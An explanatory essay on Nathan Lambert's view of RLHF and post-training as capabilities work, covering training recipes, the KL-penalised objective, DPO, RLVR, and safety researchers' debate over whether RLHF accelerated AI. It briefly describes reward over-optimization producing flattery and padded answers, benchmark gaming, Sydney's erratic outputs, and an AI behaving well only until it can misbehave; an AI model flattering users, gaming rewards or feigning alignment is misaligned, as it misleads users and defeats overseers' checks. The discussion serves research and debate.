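# Nathan Lambert's view of RLHF and post-training as capabilities work

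## What RLHF and post-training are, and who Nathan Lambert is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people would probably prefer. AI safety researchers developed its modern form from 2017 onwards, and it has been a standard part of building commercial AI products since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This history raises the question of whether work on RLHF, and on the wider set of techniques that grew up around it, is safety work. Nathan Lambert, who has trained many models with these techniques and wrote a textbook on the subject, mostly describes them as ways to make language models more capable, pleasant and useful.

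Lambert entered the University of California, Berkeley in 2017 to study microelectromechanical systems, but decided on arrival that he should be working on AI. He finished a doctorate on machine learning and robotics in 2022. He describes his career since then in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open AI models, where by his own account he wasted his time until ChatGPT came out. He then wrote a blog post explaining RLHF that went viral, and the company had him form a team as a result. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where he led post-training for Olmo, a family of language models that Ai2 publishes along with their training data and code. He left Ai2 in June 2026 and is now executive director of Trillium Labs, which he calls "my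 new post-training non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026).

Lambert started the textbook as a website in 2024 because he could find no written explanation of several methods that laboratories were already using. Manning published the print edition, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in July 2026, and the web version remains free. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, Lambert concedes that the title is "a little outdated". He also writes there that the core of modern post-training was "born in the alignment field" and that the people who created it deserve incredible credit. Lambert himself takes part in the AI safety community. He mentors fellows at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and MATS's *Nathan Lambert -- Character Training* describes a project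 on how training shapes a model's personality. In October 2026 he gave a guest lecture in Harvard's course on AI safety.

### From a base model to an assistant

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces a whole passage by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens from the web, books and computer code. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

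An example in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows this in practice. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to other subjects, including the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and an international convention on plant varieties. He gave the same prompt to Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by training Llama 3.1 further. That model answered in two sentences that Bush was the president in 2006 and that he served from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009.

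Both outputs contain the right name, so the base model already had the fact. It kept writing after the name because the web pages it learned from rarely end right after an answer.

Post-training covers everything developers do to turn the first kind of model into the second, and much more. Lambert (2026) writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the term originated at OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, trains it on comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

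Lambert makes two claims that are easy to confuse, one about preference tuning and one about post-training as a whole. He writes that preference tuning, including RLHF, is "largely about style of language" and subtle preferences, with a smaller gain in capability. His claim about post-training as a whole is much stronger. In November 2026 he wrote that it had gone in 18 months from a fairly lightweight process to "the core lever of frontier model progress". The evidence for this second claim may come entirely from RLVR, in which case it would not be evidence about RLHF.

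### The three-stage recipe

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model from March 2022, set the pattern that most developers followed for the next two years. Its recipe had three stages. The figures below come from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to about 10,000 prompts. The developers then train the base model on these examples exactly as before, by next-token prediction, except that every text now has the form of a question followed by an answer. Afterwards the model answers questions instead of rambling on from them.
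2. **The reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model produces several answers and people judge which they prefer. The developers fit another model to these judgements, so that it gives any answer a single score for quality.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answers a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the fine-tuned model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats until the scores stop improving.

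SFT already yields a model that answers questions, but the second and third stages are useful because people can judge many things that they cannot specify. In *Lecture 1* of his course on the book, Lambert points out that it is easy to judge which of two poems is better and hard to write a masterpiece. It is just as hard to write down a formula for "helpful". SFT also trains the model token by token towards one given answer, so it carries no information about which answers to avoid. A comparison provides that information because it includes a worse answer as well as a better one, and it judges each answer as a whole.

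The reward model turns comparisons into scores by means of a simple assumption. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded judgements as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

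### What the reinforcement learning stage maximises

The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, fitted to a limited number of judgements, and a model that chases its score too hard will find the places where the two part company. Researchers call this over-optimization. Answers grow longer because length happens to score well, or the model flatters its users. The usual defence is to penalise the model for moving far from where it started. In words, the aim is to get the highest expected reward, minus a charge for the distance travelled. In symbols, the developers look for the model π that maximises

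E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that π generates, and π_ref is the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

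For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution. Each answer gets a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, let π* be the model with these probabilities, and let Z be the sum we divide by to make them add up to one. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

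Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. It gives a plain answer 80% of the time, with a reward of 1, and a well-formatted answer 20% of the time, with a reward of 2. With β = 1, the plain answer gets a weight of 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17 and the formatted one 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, so the formatted answer rises from 20% to about 40%. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 × e² ≈ 5.91 and 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.92, so the formatted answer rises to about 65%.

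Training stops at 40%, even though the reward model scores the formatted answer higher, because going further would add more penalty than reward. With β = 1, a model that always gave the formatted answer would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, for a net of 0.39. The untrained model has no penalty, so it nets its average reward of 1.2. The 40% mixture nets about 1.30.

The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Actual training only approximates this ideal solution, and a real model's probabilities are rarely exactly zero, but this limit fits Lambert's remark that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point.

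Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut introduced in 2023, rearranges the same solution to express the reward in terms of the ideal model, as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when this expression is put into the formula for comparisons, because that formula depends only on differences between rewards. Developers can then train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert used DPO for several of his own models, and estimates that it achieves 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and effort.

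### RLVR, and how the recipes changed

RLVR also uses reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model trained on human preferences. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code the model has written, and the model earns the reward if it passes. Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, can't be checked this way.

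Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 coined the term RLVR in the paper on Tülu 3, which they released in November 2024. Tülu 3 first went through SFT on about a million examples, most of them written by other AI models, and then preference tuning on about a million pairs of answers. RLVR was still a small final step, using some 10,000 prompts mainly to strengthen core skills such as mathematics.

DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reversed the proportions in January 2025. Lambert describes four steps. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, sampled from an earlier model and heavily filtered. The second and main step was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the results stopped improving. DeepSeek then ran another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest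 general queries. The last step was more reinforcement learning, which mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. RLHF in the InstructGPT sense is only part of this last step.

By 2026 several leading developers had stopped trying to teach one model everything in one run. Lambert discussed the newer recipes with Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 colleague, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and multi-step computer tasks all at once eventually improves one skill at the expense of another. So these developers train a specialist model for each domain, which separate teams can do in parallel, and then merge the specialists into one. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced a technique for merging them with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. The final model writes its own answers, and training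 moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialist for that domain. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists. Other developers, including Microsoft, have kept closer to the R1 pattern.

The 2022 recipe has largely changed. In the same conversation, Lambert says that developers now use few human-written demonstrations, that human comparisons probably remain but matter less than synthetic data, and that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He is describing what is publicly known, since the leading companies do not publish their full recipes. So in arguments about whether RLHF helped or harmed safety, a finding about InstructGPT may not apply to a model from 2026.

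### Capabilities, and two meanings of "alignment"

Capabilities are what a model is able to do, as opposed to what it tends or tries to do, but the two can be hard to separate. The base model, Llama 3.1, could already produce the name of the person who was president in 2006, so on a strict reading post-training changed only its tendencies. For someone who wants a question answered, though, the post-trained version, Tülu 3, can do something the base model could not do reliably. Much of the disagreement over whether RLHF is capabilities work comes from people using different readings of the word.

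"Alignment" is a more confusing term, because two groups use it differently. In industry it means making a model behave as its users or makers want. Lambert's publisher uses the word this way in describing his book, promising to show how models can "better match the needs and expectations of their users". Lambert does too when he describes preference tuning as aligning models to human preferences. In this sense, a model that learns to give shorter and friendlier answers has become better aligned.

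Safety researchers usually use "alignment" in a more demanding sense, to mean making an AI's aims safe even when the AI is very capable, including when people can no longer check its work. A chatbot's courteous and reliable behaviour is some evidence of this kind of alignment, but a system with quite different aims could behave the same way for as long as doing so served those aims. RLHF plainly produces alignment in the industry's sense, since it trains directly on what people say they prefer. A model's popularity with its users does not show whether RLHF also contributes to alignment in the safety researchers' sense.

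## Lambert's case that post-training makes models more capable and useful

Lambert admits in *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, an Interconnects essay from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, that he had read little of what safety researchers wrote about alignment. He defines alignment as the problem of capturing human values in advanced computer systems, and AI safety as research that aims to reduce existential risk. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as any system powerful enough to replace people at a task. He had always felt alignment "needed to be treated differently from AGI", but had never taken the time to figure out how.

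Lambert treated alignment as a present problem, separate from AGI. Companies were already training chatbots on people's preferences, so capturing human values was a practical matter however far off AGI might be. He called alignment "a real problem" and wanted the people working on it to join forces with those who study bias and fairness. He declined to comment on existential risk until people could discuss alignment productively. He worried most that the market would consolidate far more than it had under the technology giants in the previous decade.

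### A performance tool

In *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter of the RLHF Book that was online by October 2025, Lambert wrote that RLHF and related methods had moved from "philosophical motivations of alignment to being primarily an empirical tool". He thought it more likely that companies wanted RLHF "as a performance tool, rather than a safety one". In the chapter's 2026 version, *Crafting Model Character and Products*, he presents this as the industry's perspective and adds that the performance is "capturing users' interests".

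Lambert's main example is character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality and manner. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024. According to Amanda Askell, who worked on it there, she writes down a trait, and the model generates questions related to it, answers them and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic had earlier used much the same procedure, called Constitutional AI, to make models less harmful. Lambert sees companies' current attention to personality as a sign that RLHF has grown from a philosophically grounded research area into practical engineering.

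That is weak evidence about anyone's motives. Companies publish little about character training, as Lambert complains, and in the announcement he quotes, Anthropic describes it as part of "alignment fine-tuning". Anthropic may mean alignment only in the industry's sense, but the quotation does not make this clear.

In AI safety, "capabilities work" means research that makes AI more powerful. The term fits Lambert's view only roughly, because in his sense a model performs better if people enjoy it more, even if it can do nothing new. He comes closest to the term in a lecture slide headed "Done right, preference tuning helps capabilities/skills too", but there he is making a separate claim about skills.

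### Style as substance

The slide comes from a lecture on why RLHF once had a bad reputation. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert recalls that around 2023 many people dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed tone, length and layout without adding new abilities. He accepts most of that description but objects to the word "just". The chapter summary in Manning's print edition also says that RLHF mainly changes style, tone and format, but isn't "just style".

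Lambert's textbook gives two example answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt one tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests a single quick run-through and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. Lambert presents the pair as a contrast in style, but the warmer answer also contains better advice, which helps his case that style is intertwined with the information itself.

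The online library that accompanies the book offers a cleaner comparison. It shows three models' answers to the same 16 prompts before and after preference tuning with DPO, with each model's base model and SFT stage held constant. Before DPO, the answers tend to be a single block of prose. Afterwards, they keep the same facts but open with a definition and continue under headings and in numbered lists. Lambert finds the later answers easier to read and use, but this is his own judgement, not the result of a blind test, and some readers would prefer the prose.

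Users seem to care about a model's manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight, and users protested so intensely that it restored the model for paying users within about a day. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert uses the episode to show how much a model's personality matters to people. It also shows that people can grow attached to a model, and he warns in the same lecture that children may become addicted to AI. He argues that if RLHF makes models more fun to use, it has delivered value regardless of its effect on benchmark scores, but that standard makes it hard to distinguish an engaging model from a good one.

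### What preference tuning does to skills

Lambert's second claim is that preference tuning, done well, also makes models better at tasks with right answers. In Tülu 3, the DPO stage made the model better than the SFT version at mathematics, coding and following instructions, as well as chattier. Lambert reports similarly broad gains for Olmo 3 and for SmolLM 3, a small open model. These comparisons are between the same model just before and just after the preference stage, so RLVR can't be the cause. In June 2026 he told Finbarr Timbers on the Interconnects podcast that he found it "very remarkable" how much models learn from just comparisons between answers.

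The comparisons don't have to come from people, however. Timbers explained in that conversation that the Olmo 3 team paired answers from larger and smaller models of the same family and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. A model trained on such pairs may learn some of the larger model's problem-solving as well as its style. That gain would be evidence that preference tuning works as a method, but it would be little evidence about human feedback.

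Olmo 3's SFT stage imitates text written by other developers' models, mostly Qwen and DeepSeek, and that text is far from what Olmo's base model would have produced by itself. Lambert hypothesizes that this imitation leaves minor flaws, which DPO then corrects. Developers who draw their SFT examples from their own models would have fewer flaws to correct, which would explain why DPO has dropped out of most leading recipes. Timbers was less sure that DPO deserved to be dropped. He said NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from a traditional RLHF stage at the end of the recipe for Nemotron 3 Super, after several rounds of RLVR. He suspects that fashion explains some of the changes in recipes better than careful testing does.

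Lambert's own lecture also presents evidence that preference training can weaken some capabilities. In 2023 the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, reported that DPO brought "improvements in human preference evaluation but degradation in benchmark evaluation". A 2024 paper Lambert co-wrote found that preference methods, when run in loops or on abundant data, can improve chat while making models worse at mathematics and coding. The Olmo 3 team had to choose between versions that scored highest on chat benchmarks and one that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning, and it released the latter.

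Chat benchmarks made the trade tempting. AlpacaEval, a widely used one, has another language model judge the answers, and developers found that longer answers scored better. In April 2024 one group reported that a model with only 7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-4 on it, but Lambert says that result does not hold up in real use. The abuse grew bad enough that AlpacaEval's makers added a correction for length. In 2025 Meta advertised second place for Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta had entered a special version that wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emojis, and the version it released to the public later placed far down the rankings.

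A rise in people's preference for a model is poor evidence that its skills have improved. Lambert concedes that good open models have "only partially" outgrown the "just style" criticism. This leaves the narrower claim that preference tuning can improve skills if developers check for them and are willing to give up some popularity.

### The elicitation account

Lambert makes a much bolder claim about post-training as a whole, which he first explained with an analogy to Formula 1. He published *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* on Interconnects in early 2025, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. Lambert wanted to explain how models could improve so much on mostly the same base model. Formula 1 teams, he writes, start each year with a new chassis and engine, then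 spend the season working on aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain far more during a season than they do from one chassis to the next. In the analogy, the base model is the chassis and post-training is the season's work, which extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour that the base model already has.

Lambert's example from his own work is OLMoE, a small Ai2 model. The team released a first version in the fall of 2024 and later a second with new post-training, which raised the model's average across popular benchmarks from 35 to 48. Lambert adds the slight qualification that the team left "the majority of pretraining" unchanged. He also counts a late phase of next-token training on high-quality text as post-training, which others might count as pretraining. The 13-point gain reflects everything the team changed, so we can't tell from it how much came from SFT, preference tuning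 or RLVR.

The elicitation theory sounds very similar to the well-known Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, proposed in the 2023 paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. In his 2025 Interconnects essay, Lambert introduces the hypothesis as "another name" for the elicitation theory. In the later textbook version of the passage, he calls it "a related idea". He argues in both that the hypothesis is wrong.

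He has two objections. The first is that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains often don't carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta would never have trained its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. The second is that the changes seen in reasoning models aren't superficial. When developers take a base model with no post-training and apply reinforcement learning to some mathematics problems, the model can learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests.

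The second objection shows that the change is large, but not where the ability came from. Lambert's view on that in 2025 was close to LIMA's. He argued that reinforcement learning reinforces behaviour "already latent in the pretraining dataset". His evidence was that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems far surpassed the results of OpenMathInstruct 2, a project that tried to teach mathematics by SFT on up to 14.3 million examples. He reasoned that so few problems could hardly have taught the model a skill it lacked. But the number of problems understates the amount of training, because the model tries each one in many different ways. Lambert also acknowledged research showing that post-training can teach new skills. He thought the hard part was knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it was "often safer" to assume that pretraining had covered it.

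### Where the compute goes

In the textbook, Lambert now expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter recipes, the kind a developer might use to specialise an existing model, and not for the compute-heavy training behind leading models.

The reason is that post-training has grown in scale. For R1, the model that made RLVR famous, DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning and 2.8 million on pretraining the base model, so reinforcement learning was about 5% of the total. By December 2025, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, from a non-profit with far less money than the leading companies, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU hours. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, Lambert showed figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5%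 of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 and 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%.

These figures measure the companies' spending and are only indirect evidence of what it achieves. Pretraining can also grow while its share falls, since 7% of a budget ten times as large is slightly more than 67% of the original one. Some of the new compute goes to overheads such as monitoring models' reasoning, which OpenAI said uses around 20% as much compute as running the models. Still, companies that can choose where to use their chips have moved a great many into post-training, which would be odd if they were getting little in return.

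Very little of this growth is RLHF as InstructGPT's developers practised it. R1's main step rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. The longest runs Lambert describes come from software engineering and web research, where a model works through a task over many steps. Some of the reward comes from language models that grade work no program can check, so "verifiable" is a loose term for this training, but those grades are not human preferences either. Almost all the evidence for his claim that post-training has become the core lever of progress is therefore about reinforcement learning on tasks. RLHF deserves some indirect credit, since the textbook calls it "the bridge" that led developers to invest in reinforcement learning for language models.

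### Eliciting a capability and creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a way to decide whether a model has gained an ability or only become more reliable at using one it already had. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget, such as a set number of attempts. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds behaviours from outside the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so if the set included every behaviour with nonzero probability, almost nothing would count as new.

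They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). For two answers a and b, it follows that

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

A rare answer overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, outweighs its disadvantage in starting probability.

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. With β = 0.1, correct answers get a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0 and wrong ones 0.999, so the trained model is right about 96% of the time. A sample of 1,000 answers from the base model would have had a 63% chance of including at least one correct solution. By Li and Liu's test, the improvement is therefore elicitation, although it looks like a new ability when the model is allowed only one attempt.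 If the base model had succeeded once in a billion attempts, the same training would have raised its success rate only to about once in 45,000.

They describe four situations. Some behaviour is already common, such as following a requested format, and training only stabilises it. Some is rare but appears if one samples enough, like the solution in the example. Some lies behind a barrier because it takes a long series of steps, each unlikely, and ordinary sampling almost never completes them all. Some is out of reach until the developers add new information or a stronger base model. To cross a barrier, developers have to change how the model produces its attempts. They can let it search among partial solutions, reward good intermediate steps, or give it tools and an environment that supply information it lacks.

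Lambert's concession distinguishes light recipes from compute-heavy ones, but for Li and Liu a huge run that stays close to the starting model is still elicitation, and a small SFT run on a stronger model's solutions may create a new capability. Both distinctions classify much of current training the same way, because the most compute-heavy training is also the kind that involves tools. Microsoft's figures, which Lambert included in his Cornell talk, show that a typical attempt at a mathematics or science problem takes 7 minutes and a single turn, while a software engineering task takes 93 minutes and 249 turns, in which the model can run its code and find out what went wrong.

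Li and Liu report no experiments, and they say that accessible support has no unique measure. Whether a solution counts as accessible depends on the budget, since a large company could find one that appears once in a million attempts but a student could not. The test can therefore give different answers about whether post-training creates capabilities. It does rule out inferring that post-training created a capability from a higher score alone. Most of the scores cited for post-training, including OLMoE's, come without the repeated sampling of the base model needed to apply the test.

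### Character and safety

Lambert still sees safety as part of RLHF and post-training. The textbook's first chapter describes the core of RLHF as "a lens for studying the grand problems facing modern forms of AI", above all how to build human values and objectives into systems that people use every day. He also points out that character training can instil any trait, good or bad.

In the last lecture of his course, Lambert says that even character training often looks like a tool for retaining users rather than for safety. Earlier in the same lecture, he argues that as AI works by itself for longer, confidence in the nature of the models "will be crucial to trust". On 30 November 2026, he listed research questions he considers vastly underexplored, including how the creation of a model's personality affects safety, trust and the spread of language models. He also has a hunch that all data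 work on a truly great model will become a kind of character training, because every small trade-off influences how the model sees itself and the world. If he is right, developers who train only for performance are also shaping the model's character.

### Open recipes and their risks

Lambert has spent most of his career publishing what the leading companies keep private, mainly for scientific reasons, because outsiders can't study methods they can't see or afford to run. After ChatGPT, many open groups concluded that they could do without RLHF. They also couldn't afford the preference data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. According to Lambert, the companies that embraced RLHF early won out. He sees the same thing happening again on a larger scale, and said at Cornell that complete, frontier-level post-training was "rapidly becoming less accessible". Openness also matters for accountability,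 because several companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, but nobody outside can tell how hard they try to make the models comply.

Lambert (2026) also acknowledged "very real risks of AI" in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a podcast from September, but he wanted to know how much of the growing alarm inside AI companies came from evidence and how much from a shift in culture. The following month, in *Interconnects*, Lambert (2026) revisited his heavily criticized claim that the world would have been fine if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April 2026, had been open for anyone to download. His evidence was GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model he considered comparable, which had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster. He largely stood by the claim, but said he was nervous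 about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

By mid-November Lambert was calling a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open model "a matter of when, not if". He still opposed restrictions because they would be easy to impose, but the resulting concentration of power and loss of safety research would be far harder to undo. He has worried about concentration of power since 2023. A month without a catastrophe is weak support for the other half of the argument, especially since he expects a major hack.

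Most of this debate concerns the models themselves, but a published recipe carries a somewhat different risk. If post-training can draw as much out of an existing base model as Lambert believes, a good recipe can improve every open model that people have already downloaded. The rising cost of the best recipes limits how many people can use them this way, though Lambert hopes new funding will help open research meet that cost.

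## What safety researchers say RLHF was for, and whether it did harm

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he hoped it would lead to ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, some people in AI safety thought this research had mainly helped start a commercial race. He answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

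He argues that the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI is to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it towards actions that score well. He never expected this basic version to be enough. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, which would leave little time to correct it. But many of the proposed remedies also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in iterated amplification, people use AI helpers to evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong with it later.

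Christiano therefore wanted to build the basic version first. A warning that RLHF will fail on some future problem persuades few people if nobody has implemented RLHF or seen the problem, and a working system lets researchers test their predictions about failure. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI on tasks people can't easily check, gave another reason in a comment under *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating had helped or the human labels alone had produced the result.

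Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field who rejects most of its research, valued at least one result of the early work. He praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on summarising text because the researchers had anticipated that too much optimization would break their method and had measured how much it could withstand.

Still, Christiano rejects "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'". He wants researchers to show that a project addresses an important failure, such as a model not giving its users information it has. Lambert would find little to object to in this. Both think that better RLHF makes models more useful whether or not it solves the safety researchers' problem, and that it adds only modestly to a model's skills. They disagree about how commercially important RLHF is, and the accusation that it did harm depends on that importance.

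### The capabilities externality

Work meant for safety has a capabilities externality if it also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. RLHF could do this directly, by making models more skilled, or indirectly, by making them attractive enough to bring in money for the next generation. If Lambert is right that RLHF mostly changes style, the direct effect is limited but the indirect one is not, since a change of style that wins customers helps pay for chips as well as any other improvement. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argues more generally that practical alignment work is "accelerationist" because it makes AI more appealing to customers, investors and governments. He admires Christiano's essay but thinks it only partially addresses this problem.

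Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. In a comment under Christiano's post, he estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

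Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but Habryka turned out to be using a very broad definition of AI investment, which put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept such an increase. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending.

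### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

RLHF's effect is ChatGPT's effect multiplied by the share of ChatGPT's success that was due to RLHF. Habryka put that share at half or more, which on his figures makes RLHF's effect at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. If he is right, both RLHF's share and the harm it did are close to zero.

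Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. The models may have differed in other ways. Both learned from human ratings, so the comparison is more about the reinforcement learning step than about human feedback in general.

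Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that the evidence goes against Christiano. He cites OpenAI's finding that its labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. He takes the larger model to have already gone through SFT, but it had no fine-tuning, so the finding shows the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. OpenAI's labellers also preferred the RLHF models to SFT models of the same size, which better supports Ngo's point. But the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to him that InstructGPT was trained on the labellers' own judgements and had probably overfitted to their tastes.

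Ngo's other example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023, which produced what he calls "fairly unhinged outputs". He says it had no RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess when Habryka first used the example. A commenter in the same thread blamed Sydney's behavior on poor training by Microsoft, because it repeated itself in a way that other companies' models without RLHF did not.

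Sydney suggests that the head-to-head tests could have missed RLHF's effect on a chatbot's worst answers. Ordinary test questions mostly measure typical answers, but a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries about the worst ones, especially when users are trying to provoke them. RLHF might improve the typical answer only slightly and still determine whether a large company can sell the product without embarrassing itself.

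Christiano said in January 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Given later events, he seems to have underestimated it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that RLHF would work, and Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This fits Lambert's observation that the companies that adopted RLHF early won out. But nobody has launched the same chatbot with and without RLHF, so the size of the effect remains a guess. Today's large post-training budgets don't show how big it was either, because they go mostly to RLVR.

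### Whether someone else would have done it

Even if RLHF explains half of ChatGPT's effect, the research did that much harm only if nobody else would have developed RLHF. If rivals would have had an equally good chatbot six months later, the research moved investment forward by six months and created little new investment. Christiano was sure that others would have built RLHF eventually. He believed that ChatGPT came from the team of John Schulman, who had pioneered PPO, and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without Christiano.

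Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against the work. He added that apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. Ngo extends the point to DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, then moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. So at all three companies, the person who would otherwise have done the work was also a safety researcher.

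This shows who was first, but not how long others would have taken. It still weakens the claim that RLHF was about to appear anyway, as does Lambert's report that many open groups thought they could do without RLHF even after ChatGPT had demonstrated it. A delay of a year or more seems possible for competitors that imitate others, but harder to believe for a company with OpenAI's talent and an obvious reason to want obedient models.

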